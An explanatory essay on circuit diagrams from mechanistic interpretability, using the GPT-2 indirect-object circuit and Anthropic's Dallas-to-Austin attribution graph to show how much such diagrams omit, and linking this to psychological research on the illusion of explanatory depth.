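# Circuit diagrams of AI models and the illusion of understanding

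## Circuit diagrams and the question of how well a model is understood

A circuit diagram of an AI model uses a few labelled boxes, joined by arrows, to represent the computation that led a neural network to some output. These diagrams come from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks. Researchers first drew them for networks that classify images and later for large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

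Circuit diagrams meet a real need. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the procedure that trains a model but not the mechanisms that training produces, and that in almost all cases they do not understand those mechanisms. A diagram with half a dozen boxes appears to explain some of them, but it may explain less than it appears to, leaving both the people who draw it and the people who read it thinking they understand the model better than they do.

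### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, are words, fragments of words and special characters. To write a paragraph, the model repeats this calculation, adding one token each time.

The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so the list for a pronoun can take in information from a noun ten words earlier. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Each part adds its result to the list it receives, so a list *h* that enters a layer leaves it as *h* + *a* + *m*, where *a* comes from attention and *m* from the MLP. The final list is therefore the first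 list plus everything the layers added. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains, this is why researchers can split the computation into contributions from separate parts and ask how much each one mattered.

Anyone with a copy of the model can read every number in this arithmetic, but the numbers don't explain much. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that even from a complete mathematical specification of one pass through a model, we could not tell whether it was matching superficial patterns in language or using something like concepts that mirror the structure of the subject. Answering that kind of question requires simplifying, so it isn't enough to object that circuit diagrams simplify.

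### Features, circuits and two well-known diagrams

Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly doesn't work, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of both cats and cars. One common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons. Researchers therefore look for patterns of activity across neurons. A feature is a pattern that researchers treat as one unit and give a meaning, such as "Texas" or "plural noun".

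The definition of a "feature" is not settled. Bereska and Gavves require that a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues instead require that activity in the feature predicts the presence of a concept, and that changing the feature affects how the model expresses that concept. They also warn that finding one such pattern does not show it is the only one the model has for that concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, add that people use the word sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for the thing in the world that the part stands for. Circuit diagrams have the same ambiguity. The label "Texas" on a box is a name somebody gave to some numbers, but readers can easily take it to mean the idea of Texas, including everything a person knows about the place.

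A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that researchers say carries out one behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) launched the circuits research programme.

An early and much-cited circuit diagram of a language model came from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on unfinished sentences that name two people and then name one of them again as the giver of something. If Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text breaks off just as John is handing a drink to somebody, the model supplies "Mary". The components in this case were attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26, which they sorted into seven classes and named after their apparent jobs. Their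 figure has the words of the sentence down the left side, a box for each class, and arrows for the flow of information. The three main classes match a recipe that a child could follow:

1. Duplicate Token Heads mark that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) turn the next class away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads copy the name that is left, "Mary", to the output.

Much of the diagram's explanation comes from its labels. A reader can more or less reconstruct the algorithm from them alone.

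That diagram describes a task, and its evidence comes from many sentences with the same structure. A more recent kind of diagram describes what happened on a single prompt. The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does the same or has memorised the answer.

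They began with an attribution graph, which shows for one prompt how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They computed the graph from a replacement model, a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the original network, and then pruned it. Next they grouped features with related meanings by hand into supernodes, labelled boxes that each stand for several features. This is slow work, and researchers have started to pass it to other language models. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, an automated version found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts of the Dallas type.

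In the published diagram, an arrow runs from a "Dallas" box to a "Texas" box, and then to a box labelled "say Austin". A second path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to the same box. The diagram takes about ten seconds to read and looks like reasoning. Experimental evidence also supports it. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

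The researchers were also frank about the limits of their work. They reported that the two-step route exists alongside a shortcut, and that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they chose to present were successes, and they call the simplified pictures "highly distilled and subjectively determined". A careful reader of the text would know all this, but someone who looked only at the pictures might not.

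The example's reputation has grown. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic way of describing attribution graphs, calls the Dallas circuit "particularly well-understood" and notes that researchers found very similar circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That description may well be right, but it depends on which of several meanings of "understood" is intended.

### Four things that "understanding" runs together

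Felt understanding is how well a person says or believes they understand something. Tested understanding is how well the person can explain, predict or manipulate the thing when asked to. Trust is an attitude towards the system itself, which people report when asked, whereas reliance is acting on the system's output. An explanation is true if it describes the mechanism correctly, whether or not anyone believes it.

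Trust, felt understanding, tested understanding and the existence of a correct diagram are separate things, as a lift shows. A woman who rides to the ninth floor every morning trusts the lift completely. If asked how it works, she says confidently that a motor at the top winds the car up on a cable. But she can't explain why the motor has to work harder to bring an empty car down than to send it up, because her account leaves out the counterweight, which is heavier than the empty car. She feels she understands the lift much better than she does, and her trust never depended on either her felt or her tested understanding. The mechanic can answer the question but doesn't trust the lift, because he has seen the brakes. A correct drawing of the mechanism hangs in the machine room, and it would be correct even if nobody had ever looked at it.

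The same four distinctions apply to the Dallas diagram. A reader may feel that the model's method is now clear but still be unable to predict what the model will do with a different city, or with the "capital" features suppressed. The reader may also become more inclined to believe the model about geography. The diagram may or may not match what the network computes.

When interpretability researchers define their goal, they usually mean understanding that can be tested. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. A person who has followed one diagram of one prompt, however clear, is still far from meeting this standard.

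People outside the field have to decide how much to trust AI models. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor who consults a model about a perplexing case and gets an intriguing diagnosis. They argue that a 95% score on a medical benchmark doesn't settle whether she should believe it, because a model can reach that score with shortcuts that fail on an unusual patient, so she needs to know something about how the model produced the diagnosis. If they are right, accounts of what goes on inside models will affect decisions like hers, and a false account that raises her trust could do harm.

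### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how a model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. Most of this literature now uses that distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that researchers often confuse the two, and they think the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

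An explanation can help people without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented case. Suppose a system explains its answers by highlighting parts of the input, choosing random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will quickly learn to believe the nicer-looking explanations and will do better at their task, even though the highlighting doesn't show how the model reached any answer. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. Their ratings measure plausibility, because people who need the explanation don't already know how the model works.

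*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) also found no consistent relation between the two properties when it measured them in several language models. It scored how plausible the explanations of the models' outputs were and how well researchers could recover circuits from the models. Models of the RoBERTa family had some of the most plausible explanations but often comparatively weak circuit scores, while several BERT models showed the reverse. The study covered one task and a group of older, smaller models, so it proves little about current systems, but it is evidence against using one score as a stand-in for the other.

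Both properties come in degrees. Any explanation is an approximation that leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs. Circuit researchers also use "faithful" in a narrower sense that is easy to misread. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model when they switch everything else off. A circuit could pass that test and still omit parts that the intact model uses, so they test for completeness separately.

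Barez and colleagues argue that researchers often show that their outputs are understandable and informative to humans, but pay less attention to whether they are faithful. As a result, they say, the field rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

### The argument for an illusion

The argument that circuit diagrams mislead people draws on interpretability research, psychology and user studies of AI systems. It can be laid out as six premises and a conclusion.

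1. A published circuit diagram leaves out most of the computation it describes.
2. People overrate their understanding of how mechanisms work. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and it comes to light when people have to explain the mechanism.
3. Pictures, visible parts and labels raise that rating further.
4. Explanations of AI systems raise felt understanding, or trust, more than they raise tested understanding.
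5. Convincing accounts of neural networks have proved wrong or incomplete.
6. Expertise does not prevent the error.

Therefore, circuit diagrams lead people to overestimate how well a model is understood.

Researchers dispute all six premises, and the argument needs most of them. Omission alone does no harm. A road map leaves out nearly every building in a town, and no driver concludes that the town has none. The argument needs the psychological premises to explain why omissions would lead people to overestimate how well they understand a model. Even if those premises are true, the omissions would be harmless if the diagrams captured what matters, so the argument also needs the record of failed accounts to show that diagrams can miss it. The premise about expertise answers the objection that only outsiders are at risk because the people who make the diagrams know what they removed.

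Much of the psychological evidence concerns bicycles, zips and brain images, so the argument depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the findings also apply to diagrams of neural networks.

"Overestimate" in the conclusion can also mean two things. Readers may overrate their own understanding of the model, or they may know they don't follow the details but believe, from the diagram's finished look, that the researchers who drew it do.

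## What is removed between the computation and the clean diagram

Anthropic published its method along with its results, so anyone can check the first premise, that a published circuit diagram leaves out most of the computation, against the Dallas diagram. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to produce an attribution graph from a language model, and Lindsey and colleagues applied that method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper the same month. Nearly every step leaves out part of the computation. Many of the measurements come from a smaller research model with 18 layers, so they are only a rough guide to what happened with Haiku.

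### A stand-in with simpler parts

Single neurons are hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. The transcoder takes the list of numbers *x* at some layer and computes feature activations *a* = *f*(*Wx*), where *W* is a table of learned weights and *f* sets every value below a threshold to zero. It then uses more learned weights to predict the MLPs' output from the active features. "Cross-layer" means a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. Training penalises both wrong predictions and having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

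Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting ones, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. But on the other half of the test prompts, the replacement model chose a different token from the model it is supposed to explain. Haiku's transcoder was less accurate than the 18-layer model's, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7% against 11.5%.

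A stand-in can also reach the right answer by a different route from the original model's. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks for Copenhagen's country, a version with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, along with Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another. The cross-layer version collapsed the Copenhagen chain into features at the first layer. This makes the graph far easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features do reinforce one another in the original model, the graph hides it.

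### Error nodes and frozen attention

The stand-in model gives the wrong answer half the time, so it can't explain a particular answer unless the researchers correct it for that prompt. They measure the gap between the transcoder's prediction and the real MLP output and add it back as a constant. The corrected version then gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. These gaps appear in the attribution graph as error nodes.

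The corrections guarantee this match whatever the features are doing, so it is easy to read too much into it. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected stand-in to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated curve near one point but diverges from it elsewhere.

Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can interpret them. In one example graph, about 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes. Some prompts are much harder to trace. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capitals, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

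The replacement model keeps the original attention layers. For each prompt, the researchers record how strongly each attention head drew on each earlier position and hold those patterns fixed. The graph can therefore show what information moved from one word to another, but not why it moved.

Attribution graphs often omit the interesting part of a computation. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku supplies "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the earlier word mattered because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation made their graphs "essentially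 useless" in many cases, and they chose case studies where it mattered less.

### What an arrow means

Freezing attention has a purpose. Once the MLPs have gone and the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple arithmetic. The weight of the arrow from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

*A* = *a* × *w*

where *a* is the activation of the source and *w* is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming arrows. To take invented numbers, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a strength of 0.5, the arrow is worth 2. If the other arrows into the Texas feature are worth 1.5 and −0.5, its total input is 3.

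The sum is exact only for the corrected stand-in and only on this prompt. A question about Oakland requires a new graph, with new attention patterns and new errors.

An inactive feature has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to the sum and disappears from the graph, even when its absence is what needs explaining. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to mention that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, for whom they stayed on. A graph of the Jordan prompt alone would not have revealed them.

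### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The pruning algorithm scores every node by the combined strength of all the paths from it to the output. It keeps the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, then the arrows that carry about 98% of the influence left in the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one arrow in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say the thresholds are arbitrary and were chosen by hand to keep the graphs manageable.

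They also show how different thresholds change the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for, with input from removed nodes counted as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
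| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning removes 99.8% of the graph's arrows but only about a fifth of the total influence, because most of the arrows had little influence. Quoting only the first figure exaggerates how much of the computation the diagram leaves out. However, the second figure measures influence inside the stand-in, which is itself an approximation.

Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, far more than the published drawing. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) met the same problem in *DifFRACT* when they adapted the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates images. A typical graph for a feature in the image part of the network began with about 10,000 nodes, largely because the same feature appeared at many positions in the picture. Merging the copies left 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning reduced that to roughly 400. In those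 graphs, features accounted for 46% of the quantity the researchers wanted to explain and error nodes for another 30%, partly because the team capped the number of calculations per graph. Each graph explains the activity of one feature at one position and one step of the process, not a whole image. The researchers say they inspected 50 to 100 nodes of each graph, so they left most of each pruned graph unread.

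For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues added another round of pruning. They tagged nodes of interest beforehand so that pruning would keep them, and merged all the error nodes at each token into one. Both choices make a graph easier to explore, but they also mean that the "full" interactive graph already reflects some judgement about what matters.

### From hundreds of nodes to a few boxes

The researchers then group features into supernodes by hand. Some groupings are hard to object to. In a prompt about a fictional National Digital Analytics Group, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the researchers put all three features in one supernode.

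Other boxes contain features that fit the label more loosely. The "Michael Jordan" box in a prompt about basketball includes features for other celebrities, and one feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features when part of their behaviour is relevant to the prompt. In a milder case, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas. The label omits that detail, which has little to do with the question.

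A label can also make a box look like a reusable part of the model when it isn't. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would therefore have to contain different features on different prompts, and the same may be true of "say Austin".

Some labels are wrong. Researchers can check the labels of addition features by running every two-digit sum and seeing exactly when each feature is active. When they did, they found that they had mislabelled numerous features by relying on text examples alone. For example, they had taken one feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, when it actually responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They argue that the problem must be worse for features involved in refusing a request, which come in dozens of gradations.

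To make the final drawing, researchers choose some of the boxes and arrows and leave out the rest. They often omit parts that are necessary but dull, such as the many features in an addition prompt that represent only that the prompt is about mathematics. This may well be the right choice for a reader, but the 80% figure applies to the pruned graph, and there is no corresponding figure for the drawing most people see. Ameisen and colleagues intentionally did not measure whether the parts in their drawings are sufficient to produce the model's answer.

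*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing whether a few top features determine a model's output. The researchers took the three, five or ten features with the highest contributions in an attribution graph of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and fixed their activations, with some amplification. Then they made small changes to the prompt. The model's output stayed the same only 31% to 50% of the time, and on one of the two tasks, fixing more features made the result worse. The test is harsh, since an attribution graph describes only one prompt, not altered versions of it. Yu and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, which scored about 92%. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a handful of top contributors is enough to determine the output.

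### Handing the labels to another model

Two projects from 2026 that pass the grouping and labelling to language models also tried to measure how good the resulting labels are.

*ADAG* groups neurons that have similar inputs and similar effects on the output. One language model describes each group, and another uses the description to predict the group's behaviour. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values, so a perfect description would get 1. The test used eight boxes that researchers had put together by hand for the Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's on what activates each box (an average of 0.774 against 0.779) and higher on what each box does to the output (0.812 against 0.648).

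The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because it used the best of 20 attempts for every box. Scores also vary widely around the averages. Descriptions of "Texas" scored very well, at 0.871 for inputs and 0.997 for outputs. For "say Austin", the box nearest the answer, the automatic description scored only 0.437 for inputs, against the expert's 0.665, and both scored 0.598 for outputs. The label "say Austin" is very clear, but knowing roughly what the box does still leaves much of its behaviour unpredicted.

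The method in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* is simpler. GPT-5 mini reads a short description of each feature and sorts the features into named boxes, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. In the scoring test, a language model read a box's description and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged in the box. It picked correctly 81% of the time for automatic boxes about the size of human-made ones, 67% for human-made boxes and 22% for random groupings. When the model had to pick out matching snippets of text instead, the automatic and human-made boxes tied at 82%. Even when the method could use every feature in graphs of about 585 features, it put only about 208 of them into boxes.

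These scores show that a label fits the contents of its box, but not that the box is a real unit of the model's computation or that the arrows between boxes are right. The sorting ignores each feature's layer and position, and all the arrows between features. GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens, so its input already includes "Austin" when it groups the features. On arithmetic prompts, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about.

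The evidence is better for the boxes that matter most in this kind of puzzle, those for the intermediate step, such as the state in a question about its capital. Suppressing these boxes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it. The method found no such box for three of the 100 prompts. Two of the three did have suitable features that the method had missed, but in the third, no such feature remained in the pruned graph.

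### The Dallas drawing beside the full graph

Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas prompt centres on the two-step path through Texas, but the full graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass Texas. Texas features and "say a capital" features raise the probability of "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" box. One late feature lowers the probability of "Austin" specifically where "Austin" is the likely next word. The researchers suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but they are uncertain.

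They settled the groupings and labels before measuring any effects, then tested the boxes on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features reduced the activity of the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Together with the swap that produced "Sacramento", these results are strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate step for the state. A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin probably would not behave this way.

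These interventions are weaker evidence for the diagram as a whole. To get clear effects, the researchers usually had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value, because switching them off was not enough. They typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they held attention fixed throughout. Ameisen and colleagues also explain that the way they build the graph nearly guarantees that suppressing one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next. The informative results are the effects further downstream, especially the change in the model's answer.

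In a broader check on the 18-layer model, they switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence that the graphs implied correlated at 0.72 with the actual effect on later features. They also disturbed the stand-in and the original model in the same way. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably with each further layer, so a long chain of arrows deserves less confidence than a short one.

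The tests in *ADAG* on the Llama version of the circuit give some idea of how much the answer depends on the main path. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster for the first token of capital cities instead made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both results fit the two-step story. But "Austin" was still the most likely answer without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so other parts of the network must also support it. Those parts could include a shortcut like Haiku's, or Texas-related neurons that the clustering put elsewhere. The main drawing of this circuit would not help a reader decide between these, because it includes only the 50 strongest arrows among 64 clusters and drops any cluster left without an arrow.

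### Where a reader would find the omissions

The Anthropic researchers disclosed nearly all of this themselves, but the disclosures are scattered. The most general ones are in a note near the start of the Haiku paper, where the researchers admit that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They mention a shortcut when they introduce the Dallas example, and return to these direct connections from Dallas to Austin much later, after all the case studies, in a section on commonly observed circuit structure. The tagging of favoured nodes and the merging of error nodes are in an appendix.

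The Haiku paper's overview of the method mentions that error nodes can't be interpreted and that the attention patterns are fixed, and its limitations section briefly describes the main problems. The details, including the Aunt Sally and malware examples, are in the limitations section of a separate methods paper, which the Haiku paper links to. The decision not to measure the simplified drawings appears in the methods paper's evaluations section, which the paper invites readers interested in the higher-level findings to skip. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), a short announcement for a wider audience, includes only a one-word caveat in brackets, stating that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

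Readers can also inspect the graphs themselves, because Lindsey and colleagues published an interactive version alongside each case study. They recommend trying it, but say it takes time to learn and isn't needed to follow the paper. They estimate that a trained user can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture.

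## The illusion of explanatory depth

Few readers will spend an hour or two on the full graph behind a circuit diagram. Whether the diagram's omissions mislead the rest depends partly on how well people judge their own understanding, the subject of the argument's second premise. The main evidence that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms comes from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which reports twelve studies by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. They named this tendency the illusion of explanatory depth.

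### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught students to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 (shallow) to 7 (deep, expert). The training included examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, so that everyone would start with roughly the same idea of what each number meant. The experiment then had five steps:

1. The students rated how well they understood each of 48 items, such as a can opener.
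2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items and rated their understanding of those four again.
3. They answered a question about each item that required knowing the mechanism, and gave another rating.
4. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, re-rated how well they had understood the item beforehand.
5. They rated how well they understood the item now.

In the writing task, students had to state how each step caused the next and write "GAP" wherever they weren't sure how two steps connected. They could use labelled diagrams and flow charts. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, their questions for the third step included how pulling the handle of an air pump makes air enter the chamber.

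Nearly all the participants lowered their ratings over the course of the experiment. The average drop was moderate, at about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) cites an effect size of *d* = 0.49, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies.

The first six studies established the effect. The next four compared causal mechanisms with other kinds of knowledge, including facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) and procedures (cooking pasta). Ratings fell much less for facts and stories, and didn't fall for procedures. A general loss of confidence can't easily explain the difference, because failing to name a capital might shake a student's confidence as much as failing to explain a zip. The last two studies investigated what causes the effect.

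### Four possible causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overrate their explanations in particular. Gaviria and Corredor note that psychologists still disagree about these reasons. None of these experiments used circuit diagrams, so the comparisons with diagrams below are inferences.

People may confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal by following the chain, and may then assume they know it without looking. Rozenblit and Keil's finding that the illusion is strongest for devices with visible mechanisms fits this account, as do the psychologist Rebecca Lawson's bicycle studies, described by NPR Illinois (2015). Lawson asked people to choose the drawing with the chain in the right place. More than a quarter chose wrongly in one study and 43% in another. Some of the wrong drawings showed the chain around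 both wheels, which would make steering impossible.

A reader of the Dallas diagram can likewise follow the arrows while looking at the page, and might mistake this for knowledge they would still have without it. The diagram is riskier than the bicycle in one respect, because studying it more closely reveals only what the researchers chose to draw, whereas a closer look at a bicycle reveals more of the real mechanism.

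People may also feel that they know how a part works when they only know what it is called or what it is for. When Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked students to list things similar to a zip, the students often named buttons, Velcro and staples, which all hold things together, but very seldom mentioned how any of them does it. Everyday language makes this confusion worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that a person trying to pair a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves.

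The equivalent in a circuit diagram would be a box such as "say Austin". The label gives the box's supposed effect on the output, but not how the features inside produce it or when they become active. A reader might still feel that the box is the part they understand best.

A third difficulty is that explanations have no clear end. People who try to name the capital of France or cook pasta find out whether they can. But a person who explains that a zip's slider pushes the teeth together could go on to explain why the teeth stay together, and then why the slider can separate them again. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that even scientific explanations are always incomplete, because every cause works only together with other conditions. People who stop early therefore get no signal that they have.

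A circuit diagram seems to have an end, because the arrows reach the word "Austin" and nothing on the page seems to need further explanation. A reader could easily assume that the explanation is complete, even though the diagram doesn't explain the attention patterns.

Finally, people get little practice at explaining. They recall facts and follow procedures every day, and soon notice when they fail. They rarely have to explain how a lock works, so they are bad at judging how deep their knowledge is, as *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) points out. Readers of interpretability papers probably get little practice either. A reader can finish the Dallas case study without predicting what will happen when the researchers suppress the "capital" features, because the answer is on the page.

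### Related effects

Overconfidence is broader than the illusion of explanatory depth. It appears in many kinds of tasks, and psychologists usually measure it by comparing how well people think they did with how well they actually did. The illusion concerns complex causal explanations, and psychologists usually measure it by the change in a person's rating of their own understanding.

Körner and colleagues have some evidence that the illusion differs from general overconfidence. In one of their experiments, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate for their large apartment, which made them feel powerful, while others imagined urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. Across three studies, power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion. If the illusion were just general overconfidence, power should have increased both.

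The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill at a task to overestimate how good they are at it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion of explanatory depth may contribute to this effect, but also warns that part of the effect is regression to the mean. Very low test scores are often partly due to bad luck, so even people who judge themselves sensibly will tend to estimate their performance as closer to the average than their scores are. Regression to the mean would also distort measurements of the illusion of explanatory depth if researchers selected the items people had rated highest and then measured the drop in those ratings. Gaviria and Corredor avoided this problem by randomly choosing which topic each person had to explain.

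People can also feel that they understand something because experts do. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) described made-up natural phenomena to participants without explaining them. They told some participants that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not yet understand it. Participants rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists had an explanation, even though they hadn't heard it. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People seem to count knowledge as partly their own if they think they could access it.

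This effect may apply to circuit diagrams more directly than the illusion of explanatory depth does. A finished diagram is a sign that somebody understands the model, and Anthropic put its graphs online for anyone to explore. If Sloman and Rabb's result carries over, readers who never open the graphs could still feel that they understand the model better because the graphs are available. The two kinds of overestimation in the argument's conclusion would then be harder to separate, since believing that the researchers understand a model would raise readers' opinion of their own understanding.

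Relying on other people's knowledge can be reasonable. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes lay understanding as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and thinks that professional scientists may not be so different. He argues that science works anyway because scientists learn to make good use of what others understand. On this view, a reader can defer to the people who drew the Dallas diagram, as long as those people understand the model and the reader doesn't mistake deferring to them for being able to predict what the model will do.

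### Replications, and who shows the effect most

The basic drop in self-rated understanding has replicated well. Researchers have found it in both children and adults, and for topics including mental disorders, climate protection and government policy. Körner and colleagues found it for devices in their three studies, which had preregistered analysis plans and 607 participants in total.

Gaviria and Corredor found the illusion in people's understanding of history. They asked Colombian students to rate their understanding of eight events or developments in the country's recent past, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla movement, and then to explain one of them. Among the 255 students in the analysis, the average rating fell by 0.99 points on the seven-point scale (*d* = 0.66). There was a clear drop for every topic except the prolongation of Colombia's armed conflict.

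Students varied a lot around these averages. Dividing the drop by the effect size gives a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for the change in a student's rating. Since the average drop was one point, a sizeable minority of the students probably didn't lower their ratings at all.

The experiment mainly tested whether people overrate themselves more when they can't think carefully. One group had to remember a complicated pattern of boxes and two nonsense syllables, and had four seconds to give each of their first ratings. The other group had a simpler pattern and as much time as they liked. The difference in mental load had no statistically significant direct effect on the illusion.

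In further analyses, which Gaviria and Corredor describe as exploratory, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger drop, with correlations of about −0.25 in both groups. So did students with lower scores on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers. The memory result may mean that overloaded people judge their understanding less accurately, but students with weaker memories may differ in other ways too.

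Students who had taken university courses in Colombian history showed a smaller drop. This offers some hope that studying a subject properly reduces the illusion, but *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be prone to it too.

The evidence for other proposed influences on the illusion now looks weaker. Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics that people feel they ought to know about, but they could not replicate this result in their later study. A well-known set of five experiments linked the illusion to abstract thinking, in which people attend to the gist and neglect the details. Körner and colleagues statistically analyzed the earlier findings on this link and concluded that those findings had little value as evidence. It would therefore be unwise to argue that circuit diagrams must cause the illusion because they are abstract.

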